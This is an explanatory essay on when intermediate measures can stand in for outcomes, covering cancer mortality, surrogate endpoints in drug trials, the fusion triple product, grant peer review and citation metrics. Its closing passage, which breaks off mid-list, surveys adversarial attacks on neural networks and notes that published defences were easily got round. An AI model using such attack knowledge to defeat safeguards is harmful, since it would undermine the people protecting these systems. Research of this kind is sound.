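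*Cancer statistics, 2026* attributes the American decline to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, but does not say how much each contributed. A breakdown by type of cancer gives a partial answer. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* attributes 37 per cent of the fall among men between 1990 and 2006 to lung cancer, 24 per cent to prostate cancer and 16.5 per cent to cancers of the colon and rectum. Most of the lung cancer share must be due to less smoking, since treatment for that disease was still poor. Smoking causes several other cancers too, so the full contribution of the decline in smoking was probably larger.

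The other large shares are harder to explain. Bailar thought that screening might have reduced deaths from prostate cancer, but noted that they had also fallen in countries that screened little. He attributed the fall in breast cancer deaths to some mixture of screening and treatment, and could not say how much either had contributed to the fall in bowel cancer deaths. Slate Star Codex's *Cancer Progress* (2018), a blogger's review of the evidence, found near-universal agreement that prevention explained most of the overall decline. That fits the British study of returns on cancer research, in which most of the benefit came from reduced smoking.

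Treatment has probably contributed more in recent years. Since the mid-1990s, five-year survival has risen from 32 to 62 per cent for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, from 16 to 35 per cent for melanoma that has spread to distant organs, and from 2 to 10 per cent for lung cancer that has spread in this way. Overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain gains in such advanced disease. Better scans could explain some of them, because detecting small, distant tumours that doctors would once have missed adds healthier patients to the advanced group. In the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026), Rebecca Siegel, the lead author of *Cancer statistics, 2026*, calls the 70 per cent figure a "stunning victory" that is largely due to research. The society was campaigning against cuts to research funding at the time, and it prefers mortality as a measure of progress, so there is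 reason to treat her claim with caution.

### The two verdicts in hindsight

Bailar and his colleagues were right to judge progress by the death rate, which the main American cancer charity now uses. They correctly predicted that the NCI would miss its goal of halving that rate by 2000. It fell by about 3 per cent between 1984 and 1999. They were also right that less smoking would reduce deaths. In 1997 Bailar and Gornik predicted that the small decline since 1991 would resume within a few years even if it reversed.

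The 1986 statement that the country was losing the war on cancer described the death rate fairly but was a poor guide to its future, since the rate peaked only five years later. The statement also came too early to judge the research that followed the 1971 Act. With the British economists' lag of about 15 years, research from 1972 would have had its main effect on deaths from about 1987. The deaths of 1982 could at best help to judge the research of the 1950s and 1960s.

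Bailar and Gornik's conclusion about treatment was weaker than their conclusion about deaths. When others suggested that better treatment might be offsetting a rise in new cases, they called this unlikely and "irrelevant anyway". Although it is irrelevant to whether fewer people are dying, it matters a great deal to whether treatment research has failed, because treatment that holds deaths steady while cases rise is saving lives. They were also sceptical of the new hopes for molecular medicine because earlier hopes had sounded much the same. The later gains in advanced cancers suggest they were too pessimistic.

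Bailar and Gornik's advice to move money towards prevention research does not follow directly from the success of prevention. The largest gain came from people acting on a discovery scientists had made decades before, and more spending on prevention research might not produce a similar gain. Bailar and Gornik acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to prevent most cancers and that prevention research might prove as disappointing as treatment research had, but they thought it was time to find out.

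## When an intermediate measure can stand in for the outcome

Five-year survival was a poor guide to a country's cancer deaths, but drug trials often rely on signs that appear even earlier. Doctors may count immune cells in the blood instead of deaths from AIDS, or measure tumour growth instead of deaths from cancer. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, these surrogate endpoints allow smaller, shorter and cheaper trials because they occur sooner or more often than the outcome. Medical statisticians have developed formal tests of whether a surrogate can stand in for the outcome.

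### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in 1989. He wanted surrogates that would let researchers test whether a treatment affects the outcome by testing whether it affects the surrogate. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of validation methods, gives his main condition in symbols. Let T be the time until the outcome, such as death, and Z the treatment a patient receives. S(t) is the patient's record on the surrogate up to time t, and λ is the risk of the outcome at time t for someone who has not yet had it. The condition is

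λ(t | S(t), Z) = λ(t | S(t)).

Prentice required that, once we know a patient's surrogate measurements, learning which treatment the patient received does not change our estimate of the risk. Any effect of the treatment on the outcome must therefore show up in the surrogate. He also required that the surrogate predict the outcome, and that the treatment's effect on the surrogate change the average risk.

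*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, sets out the four conditions researchers usually check before using an intermediate measure as a surrogate for the outcome. The treatment must improve the outcome, it must improve the surrogate, and the surrogate and the outcome must be correlated. The treatment's effect on the outcome must also stop being statistically significant after researchers adjust for the surrogate.

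An invented trial shows why a measure that correlates with the outcome across patients cannot necessarily stand in for it. Researchers give 1,000 heart patients a drug and another 1,000 a placebo. In each group, 800 people have severe heart damage, which causes frequent extra heartbeats and an 8 per cent risk of death. The other 200 have few extra beats and a 2 per cent risk. The drug stops the extra beats in 600 of the 800 but does not repair the damage.

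| | Deaths among patients with frequent extra beats | Deaths among patients with few extra beats | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 64 of 800 (8%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 68 |
| Drug | 16 of 200 (8%) | 52 of 800 (6.5%) | 68 |

In both groups, patients with few extra beats die less often, so the surrogate and the outcome are correlated. Someone who applied the placebo group's death rates to the drug group would expect only 32 deaths, yet the drug saves nobody. The surrogate fails Prentice's criterion because, among patients with few extra beats, the risk of death is 6.5 per cent on the drug and 2 per cent on the placebo, so knowing which treatment a patient received still changes the estimate.

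The criterion is hard to use in practice. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that a single trial usually has too few patients. The treatment's remaining effect may then look insignificant only because the trial could not detect it. Meeting the criterion doesn't prove causation either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the model ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. In the worst case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, yet the treatment harms patients.

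### Comparing effects across many trials

The usual alternative is to pool many randomised trials. Each trial yields two numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. Statisticians then fit a line through the pairs:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + scatter.

In *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*, Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025) use the statisticians Daniels and Hughes's standards for the line relating a treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on the outcome. For a perfect surrogate, the intercept a is zero, so a treatment that has no effect on the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. The slope b is not zero, and there is no scatter around the line, so the effect on the surrogate exactly predicts the effect on the outcome. Researchers can check the predictions by leaving out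 one trial at a time and predicting its result from the others.

This method tests directly whether treatments that improve the surrogate also help patients. The comparison of survival gains with falls in mortality across 20 cancers addressed a similar question, but without randomised groups. Even when randomised trials are pooled, nobody has assigned the drugs to trials at random. If the stronger drugs happened to go into trials with younger patients, the line could partly reflect age. The method also needs many finished trials that measured the outcome, and researchers use surrogates in the hope of avoiding such trials.

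### The heart drugs that raised deaths

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, leaving some survivors with frequent extra beats. These beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, so cardiologists expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to prevent sudden deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985 for a different rhythm disorder. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that early safety data had already linked the drug to new rhythm problems, especially in people with heart disease.

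*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes how the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, compared flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, with a placebo. All 1,498 patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The investigators assigned 755 to one of the drugs and 743 to the placebo. They stopped the comparison early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). These patients also had 3.6 times the risk of dying from a rhythm disturbance (1.7 to 7.9).

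The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended. The investigators then tested a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that trial too because more patients were dying on it. Because the drugs were killing people in a way that the surrogate did not measure, it took a trial that counted deaths to reveal the danger. Further evidence that extra beats predict death would not have revealed it.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later wrongly applied the result to heart conditions the trial had not covered. Evidence for or against a surrogate applies only to similar drugs and patients. The philosopher Bennett Holman disputes the common view that the trial proves statistical evidence superior to reasoning from mechanisms. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, he thinks the case can't settle that question because drug companies' financial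 interests had badly biased the evidence.

### Cancer drugs approved early

Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases. The company must show an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and must then run a confirmatory trial. Most of these drugs treat cancer, and the usual surrogates are the share of patients whose tumours shrink and the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies (progression-free survival).

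Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 early approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for one use of a drug. By late 2024, trials had shown that the drug extended survival in 27 of these uses (30 per cent) and did not in 30. The effect on survival in the other 33 was still unknown. Even among the 57 uses with a known result, fewer than half extended survival.

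Quality of life matters as well as survival. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 confirmatory trials of drugs that the FDA approved early between 1992 and 2022. A third of the trials found longer survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

These figures may understate the benefit. Patients in a control group often take the new drug once their cancer grows, which can hide a survival gain, and about two-thirds of the trials gave no results on quality of life. But the FDA's confirmation of a drug's benefit does not always rest on evidence of longer survival. Naci and colleagues found that the FDA had converted 51 of the 90 approvals to regular ones, and only 25 of those had such evidence. It had confirmed the rest using surrogates again, and a second surrogate result cannot show that the surrogate was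 a good stand-in for the outcome.

### What earlier access is worth

The argument for surrogates is that patients die while researchers wait for better evidence. Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, reached patients early through accelerated approval and greatly extended their lives. Naci and colleagues estimate that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, received drugs early through the 90 approvals and gained 76,164 years of life by 2022. Three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer accounted for 68 per cent of the gain, and returns on research are similarly concentrated in a few successes.

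A surrogate can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time. Suppose that approving a drug a year earlier adds 1,000 years of life if the drug works and loses 200 through side effects if it does not. If p is the chance that the drug works, early approval adds years of life on average when 1,000p is greater than 200(1 − p), which means when p is above one in six.

That threshold is higher when spending is counted. Medicare paid an extra $20.1 billion for the early access, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, with a range from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. The argument also depends on regulators quickly withdrawing the failures. In breast cancer, final decisions took an average of 36 months for uses that did not extend survival, compared with 16 months for those that did, so patients had longer early access to the less useful treatments.

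### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

People with Alzheimer's disease have deposits of a protein called amyloid in their brains, and drug companies have developed antibodies to remove it. In 2021 the FDA approved one of these antibodies, aducanumab, because it cleared amyloid. One of the drug's two main trials had found a modest benefit to patients, and the other had failed. The agency approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024, after each had slowed patients' decline in a large trial.

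Ren and colleagues applied the trial-level method to 23 trials of seven antibodies, which included 39 comparisons between a drug and a placebo. They measured the outcome on an 18-point scale of how much dementia affects a person's thinking and daily life. When they pooled all the drugs, the line was close to what Daniels and Hughes require: a was −0.03, the variance of the scatter was 0.02, and the slope was 1.41, with a plausible range from 0.60 to 2.21. When Ren and colleagues left out each trial in turn, 95 per cent of their prediction ranges contained the observed result.

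For single drugs, the evidence was much weaker. The slope for lecanemab could have been anywhere from −1.48 to 5.54, a range that includes zero, meaning no relationship. When the researchers also drew on data from the other drugs, they found moderate relationships for lecanemab and aducanumab, but not for donanemab. When they used another common test of mental ability as the outcome, they found no clear relationship even across all the drugs.

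The pooled line also shows that a surrogate can predict an outcome without predicting a large benefit. If a drug lowers amyloid by 0.3 units on the brain-scan scale, the predicted effect is about 0.45 points less decline on the 18-point scale (−0.03 − 1.41 × 0.3 ≈ −0.45). The surrogate can be valid even if patients would not notice that difference.

That question became a public dispute in April 2026. Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, a review of 17 trials with 20,342 people, concluded that the drugs' effect on thinking and dementia severity after 18 months was "trivial". Brain swelling affected 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs, compared with 12 on a placebo. The reviewers concluded that removing amyloid did not seem to bring meaningful benefits and advised researchers to pursue other mechanisms.

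Critics objected that the review had mixed the two drugs now in use with failed ones. PhillyVoice's *Alzheimer's drugs have no meaningful effect, new analysis says* (2026) notes that four of the seven drugs had never been shown to work and that another had left the market. This is a good reason not to judge lecanemab or donanemab by the average. It is a weaker defence of amyloid reduction as a surrogate, because a drug that clears amyloid without helping patients is evidence against the surrogate. *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* (2026) reports that gantenerumab was such a drug, though it found a modest slowing of decline overall, mainly in trials of lecanemab and donanemab. But some of the failed drugs barely reduced amyloid, so their failure does not count against the surrogate.

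Longer treatment might help more. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported five-year results presented by the makers of lecanemab. Of the patients who stayed on the drug, 61.9 per cent had moved to a worse stage of the disease, compared with 77.5 per cent of a group of untreated people from outside the study. There was no placebo group for those five years, and people who keep taking a drug may differ from those who stop. A trial of donanemab in people without symptoms was still under way in September, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026). That trial may show whether clearing amyloid works better before the damage is done.

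### A measure backed by physics

Fusion researchers want to generate electricity by fusing light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, which are heavy forms of hydrogen. Nobody has built a fusion power station, so researchers can't check a measure of progress against working stations. They rely on the triple product, n × T × τ, where n is the density of the fuel, T is its temperature and τ is how long it holds its heat.

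The reason for multiplying these three comes from an energy balance that the physicist John Lawson worked out in 1955. In each unit of volume, fusion releases power equal to n²R(T)E ÷ 4, where R(T) is the reaction rate at temperature T and E is the energy per reaction. The fuel loses heat at the rate 3nT ÷ τ. Dividing the first by the second gives

fusion power ÷ heat loss = nτ × R(T) × E ÷ 12T.

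At the temperatures that matter most, which start somewhat above 100 million degrees Celsius, R(T) rises roughly with the square of T, so the ratio is roughly proportional to nTτ. Because physicists could measure the reaction rates in the laboratory, they knew what a fusion machine would have to achieve long before anyone built one that came close.

Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, compiled results from experiments since the 1950s. The table shows some of the results from tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the fuel with magnetic fields. A temperature of one keV is about 11.6 million degrees.

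| Machine | Year | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| PLT | 1976 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| JET | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| TFTR | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| ITER (projected) | 2039 | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

The best value rose about 40,000-fold in 26 years, and no tokamak has beaten it since. The National Ignition Facility in California, a different kind of machine that compresses small capsules with lasers, was the first to release more fusion energy than it put into the fuel target. In August 2021 it exceeded the triple product that theory required for ignition for the first time, and the fuel ignited. In December 2022 it produced 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, and in April 2025 it produced 8.6 from 2.08. It was still the only machine to have achieved net fusion energy in August 2026, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll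 demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026).

The theory also shows when the triple product will mislead. Wurzel and Hsu warn that higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but nothing can make up for the wrong temperature. TFTR holds the tokamak record for the triple product because its fuel was exceptionally hot, yet JET achieved a higher energy gain in 1997. The MagLIF experiment exceeded 10²¹, more than TFTR, but its temperature was far too low for that score to indicate the same progress as it would in a tokamak. In laser fusion, the triple product stops being useful after ignition because the best shots blow the fuel apart sooner and score lower. Researchers then measure energy gain directly instead. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) reports that a redesigned capsule raised the yield to as much as 2.2 times that of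 the closest comparable shot.

Even an experiment that achieves energy gain is far from being a power station. The National Ignition Facility's lasers use far more electrical energy than the fusion releases, and its gain figures leave out most of that electricity. A laser power plant would also have to fire about 5 to 20 times a second, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*. Any plant using this fuel would need systems to make its own tritium, turn the heat into electricity and withstand the conditions inside. The National Academies' *Bringing Fusion to the U.S. Grid* (2021) found that these systems largely determine whether fusion will be safe and affordable, and that important parts of them were at a very early stage. The US Department of Energy's 2025 road map still listed gaps in materials, fuel and plant engineering, according to the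 American Nuclear Society's *DOE’s latest fusion energy road map aims to bridge known gaps* (2025). Theory therefore supports using the triple product to measure progress towards energy gain, but not towards cheap electricity.

### Conditions for trusting an intermediate measure

These cases suggest seven conditions.

| Condition | Relevant case | Does checking it require observed outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
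| In randomised comparisons, changes that improve the measure also improve the outcome | Extra heartbeats failed | Yes |
| The evidence comes from similar interventions and similar people | Amyloid, where results differ between drugs | Yes |
| A realistic improvement in the measure predicts a benefit large enough to matter | Amyloid, still in dispute | Yes |
| Evaluators check separately for harms that the measure would miss | Deaths from heart drugs | Yes, for most serious harms |
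| The relationship survives once people aim at the measure | Five-year survival failed | Yes |
| A well-tested theory explains how the measure leads to the outcome | The triple product, as far as energy gain | No, if the theory has passed tests elsewhere |
| Someone will measure the outcome later and correct mistakes | Cancer drugs, often slowly | Yes, eventually |

The first condition deserves the most weight because it is the easiest to overlook when the mechanism is plausible and the correlation is strong. How much the others matter depends on the decision. A doctor with a dying patient and no other treatment can reasonably act on a surrogate that would be too weak to justify giving a drug to millions of healthy people.

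Theory can replace observed outcomes only for the steps it covers. Lawson's calculation worked because physicists had already measured the reaction rates and understood how hot fuel loses energy. Researchers who have neither observed outcomes nor a comparably good theory can still use their measures to choose what to investigate next, but they cannot yet know how much closer a better score brings them to their aim. This may be the case with safety benchmarks for AI systems more capable than people.

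## Whether peer review scores and citations predict later success

Research funders depend heavily on two intermediate measures, peer reviewers' scores for grant applications and citations to the resulting papers. Funders have tested both much less than doctors have tested surrogate endpoints. They allocate an estimated 95 per cent or more of academic medical research funding through peer review, yet Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018) reviewed 105 papers in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* and found very little evidence on how well it works.

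### Review scores at the US National Institutes of Health

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a panel of scientists scores each application, and the agency converts the score to a percentile. Lower percentiles are better, so an application at the 10th percentile is in the best tenth. NIH's institutes then fund applications roughly in order of percentile until the money runs out.

In a 2015 paper in *Science*, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the peer review scores of 137,215 grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed. Among applicants with similar publication records, career stages and institutions, a score about 10 points worse went with 7 per cent fewer papers, 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer patents. The reviewers had therefore apparently noticed something that a CV would not have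 revealed.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 per cent produced no citations.

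The two results conflict less than they seem to. Li and Agha estimated an average difference, while Fang and colleagues asked how well scores sort individual grants. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, so a 15 per cent difference is about 44 citations. But citations varied widely between grants, with a standard deviation of 574, so an average difference of 44 is easily obscured when comparing individual grants.

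*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that reviewers can identify the best 2 per cent of applications but can't usefully rank those between the top 2 and top 20 per cent, where NIH usually has to draw the line. A small average advantage from peer review may still be worth having for a funder making thousands of awards, but luck matters a great deal for a single applicant near the cut-off. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis of 620 funded grants, which found that 59 per cent would sometimes have missed out if different reviewers had scored them.

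### The missing rejected applications

Both studies left out the applications that NIH had rejected. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, explain the problem with an example from pilot training. Scores on a screening test had a correlation of 0.64 with whether trainees passed flying school, but only 0.18 among the 13 per cent with the best scores. The correlation fell because the comparison no longer included the trainees the test was best at weeding out.

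A standard formula estimates the size of this effect. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among funded applicants divided by the spread among everyone, then

correlation among funded applicants = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²).

NIH funded 17 per cent of the applications that Lindner and Nakamura examined. If scores follow a bell curve and NIH funds the top 17 per cent, the standard deviation of scores among funded applications is about 0.45 times that among all applications. A correlation of 0.5 between scores and later success among all applications would then fall to 0.25 among those funded.

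Fang and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.09 among funded grants. Applying the same formula in reverse, to estimate the correlation across all proposals, raises it only to about 0.19. The narrow range of funded scores therefore hides some of the reviewers' skill, but their scores are probably still a weak predictor. The true correlation could be higher, because the formula is accurate only if reviewers judge proposals of every quality equally well, and they may be better at spotting serious flaws than at ranking good proposals.

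Exceptions made by NIH staff distort the comparison further. Staff fund about 15 per cent of grants out of score order, choosing the poorly scored applications they find most promising, and often negotiate improvements before the work starts. Among the 1 per cent of grants in Li and Agha's data with scores worse than 50, worse scores went with more citations, probably because the staff had chosen well.

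A better test would also follow rejected work, as Wang did with papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major AI conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it turns down. Among 10,625 rejected papers, those with the highest average scores later received more citations than papers drawn at random. Wang also tested the idea behind "golden tickets", which let one enthusiastic reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. A Danish foundation has used them since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer worked about as well as a lottery. When Wang selected a tenth as many papers as the conference had accepted, choosing by average score did better by nearly 8 citation percentile points.

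This is good evidence that reviewers' combined judgement is informative even about work they reject. But a finished paper is easier to judge than a research plan, and Wang could verify later citations for only about 70 per cent of the rejected papers.

### What citations predict

If review scores predict citations poorly, the reviewers may have judged badly, or citations may be a poor measure of a study's merit. Lindner and Nakamura point out that scientists choose references partly to persuade readers, and cite striking positive results more often than equally relevant studies that found little. A reviewer who favoured a careful study that went on to find no effect would look mistaken if judged by the study's citations.

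There is better evidence that citations are connected to later use in technology. In *Science quality and the value of inventions* (2019), Poege, Harhoff and colleagues matched 4.8 million patent families with 43 million publications. They ranked patents by the quality of the science behind them, measured mainly by citations from other scientists. The highest-ranked patents were about twice as valuable as the lowest-ranked, which were worth about as much as patents with no direct link to science. This shows that citations are informative about research that inventors used, but it is weaker evidence about the much larger body of research they did not use.

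In medicine, the kinds of research that cite a paper can help predict whether it will be used in clinical work. In *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (2019), Hutchins and colleagues trained a machine-learning system to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would cite a paper. Using information from the paper's first two years, including what kinds of research had cited it, the system was right 84 per cent of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers never reach a trial and always guessing "no" would usually be right too. A citation in a trial is also only a step towards better health. In Project Retrosight's 29 case studies, academic success was almost unrelated to health benefits.

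Relationships found in older papers may also not hold for newer ones. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI tools published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with a fall of nearly 5 per cent in the range of topics studied. If AI makes papers easier to produce, a given number of papers or citations may represent less progress than it once did.

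### Papers recognised after decades

In 1958 William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a method for making graphite oxide. Scientists rarely cited their paper until the 2000s, when they began using the method to make graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The paper then received thousands of citations. An evaluator who counted citations after five years, or even after forty, would have missed its importance.

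In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Ke, Ferrara and colleagues measured such delays in 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from the number of citations it received in its first year to the number in its best year. For each year in between, they subtracted the actual number of citations from the line's value, divided the difference by the actual number (or by one if there were no citations), and added up the results. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. A paper with no citations until year 20, when it receives 100, scores 950.

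The scores for delayed recognition formed a continuum, with no clear boundary between "sleeping beauties" and ordinary papers. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum entanglement was one of the most extreme cases. Delayed recognition is therefore a real problem for predictions based on early citation counts, although most neglected papers never gain recognition.

### The disruption index

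Some researchers look at the pattern of citations as well as their number. The disruption index rests on the idea that a breakthrough replaces earlier work, so later authors cite it without citing the papers it built on. Among papers published in the next five years, let F be the number that cite the original paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

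disruption index = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R).

The index runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite the original but not its references, two cite both and 12 cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ 20 = 0.2.

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and found that the average for papers fell by around 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010. The result attracted worldwide attention, and the Trump administration cited it in a policy paper on reforming American science. Science Media Centre Spain (2023) noted that the amount of disruptive work had stayed constant while the total amount of research grew, so breakthroughs had not become rarer in absolute terms.

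Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, blamed missing data for the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper that has been cited, B and R are both zero, so the index is F ÷ F = 1, the highest possible score. A software bug had omitted 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from the 2023 study's charts, although the averages included them. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers that had this score and no recorded references in another database, and found that 93 of them did contain references.

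Such gaps are more common in older records, so scores can appear to decline over time when they haven't. Suppose papers with complete records always average 0.02, and entries with missing references score 1. If those entries fall from 10 per cent of the database to 1 per cent, the overall average drops from 0.118 to about 0.03. When Holst and colleagues removed the entries that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

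Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a fifth of the entries they could check in the critics' database were not research. The database included 456 *For Dummies* guides. They also analysed the original data with the critics' own statistical model, which makes a separate allowance for works without references. The average for papers still fell by 0.082, nearly as much as the gap between Nobel-winning papers (average 0.131) and ordinary papers (average 0.040). *Nature* published both sides in August 2026, but Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, observed that the exchange had not settled the debate.

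Both sides may be partly right. A fall of 0.082 is unlikely to be chance, but it is far smaller than the original result, in which the average for the physical sciences fell from 0.36 to zero. The comparison is rough, because the later estimate also allows for changes in how authors cite, but it suggests that missing references produced much of the original decline. Longer reference lists may account for some of the rest, as Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. Each added reference gives later papers another chance to count towards B or R, which lowers the index.

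Nobel-winning papers score highly on the index, which is some evidence that it can distinguish important papers from ordinary ones. Measuring a trend with it also requires equally complete records throughout the period. Five-year survival had a similar weakness, because changes in diagnosis altered which patients it included.

### National research assessment in the UK

The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) judges research in every university and guides about £2 billion of public funding a year. Expert panels read papers and books and give each one up to four stars. This takes a lot of work, so the government has repeatedly considered using citation data instead.

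*The Metric Tide* (2015), an independent review led by James Wilsdon, compared metrics with the panels' scores for individual papers and books in the 2014 REF. The two differed so much that the review concluded metrics could not replace the panels. Traag and Waltman (2019), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, objected that the REF exists to judge institutions, and that errors on single papers partly cancel out in an institution's total. They found that metrics agreed fairly well with the panels at the institutional level in physics, clinical medicine and public health. This agreement does not show that either method predicts later benefits. Some panels could also consult citation data, so the two methods were not fully independent.

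Metrics may become less reliable once money depends on them. The National Academies' *Measuring Research Impacts and Quality* describes how Australian researchers published more papers after funders began counting them, but the quality declined. Australia later ranked 20,000 journals for its national assessment, but dropped the ranking after a year because some managers were urging staff to publish only in the top journals.

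In 2014 the REF also began to judge research by its effects outside universities. Departments submit short case studies describing a change, such as a new treatment or law, with evidence that their research contributed to it. For the 2021 exercise, the change had to occur between 2013 and 2020, but the research could date back to 2000. This allows for long lags between research and its effects, and brings the assessment much closer to measuring outcomes. But departments choose their best examples, so the case studies have the same bias as backward tracing.

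*Measuring scientific impact beyond academia* (Ravenscroft, Liakata and colleagues, 2017) linked the 2014 case studies to the papers behind them and found that citation metrics did not correlate well with the panels' impact scores. This supports Retrosight's finding with a much larger sample. But the cases had been selected as successes, and the research behind them had to be of at least two-star quality, so the narrowed range may again have weakened the correlation.

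The weight that the REF gives to papers and other outputs has gradually fallen.

| Share of the overall result | 2014 | 2021 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and contributions to knowledge | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Impact outside academia | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Research environment | 15% | 15% | 20% |

REF 2029 (2026) published the final rules for the next exercise in November 2026, with a submission deadline two years later. The new rules drop the two-star requirement for research behind case studies, so a department can get credit for useful work that academics rate poorly. They also no longer require every researcher to submit at least one output. The organisers accept that the exercise "inevitably drives behaviour" because funding depends on the results (Corradi, Emmett and colleagues, 2026, *REF 2029 Town Hall*).

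Reformers have concentrated on the misuse of metrics. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (2013) opposed using a journal's average citation rate to judge individual papers or scientists. The Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment, which European research organisations drew up in 2022, goes further by basing assessment mainly on expert judgement, supported by metrics. This should reduce the incentive to chase citations. But the NIH studies suggest that experts' judgements of proposals are also weak predictors of later success, so funders would still need to check those judgements against results.

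Such checks are easier when outsiders can examine the data. Holst and colleagues had to use a different database partly because Park and colleagues were not allowed to share their records from Web of Science, a commercial service. In 2026 Leiden University's Centre for Science and Technology Studies decided to stop using Web of Science, partly because other researchers could not reproduce studies based on it.

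## Retrospective verdicts on AI safety research so far

Researchers have worked on some AI safety problems for more than ten years, long enough to judge the results. The final outcome of alignment research is how systems more capable than people behave, and nobody can observe that yet. Every verdict so far is therefore based on an intermediate outcome, and several of the disagreements come from people choosing different ones.

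### A decade of defending models against hostile inputs

In the early 2010s, researchers showed that a neural network, a kind of AI system that learns from examples, could misclassify an image after changes too small for a person to notice. They settled on a narrow version of the problem, in which the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, for instance by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Researchers score a defence by the share of altered images that the network still classifies correctly.

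Real attackers don't have to keep to such a limit, so a good score on this narrow test would not prove that a network was secure, although failing it would prove that the network was insecure.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, judge this field by worst-case robustness, meaning whether a system withstands the best attack anyone can find. They conclude that even the narrow problem remains largely unsolved by that standard, and they partly blame weak evaluations. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a re-examination of published defences, which found that most had only hidden the information that existing attacks relied on. An attacker who knew about such a defence could easily get round it.

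Rando and colleagues think that the field is in a worse position now that it studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They look at six areas of work:

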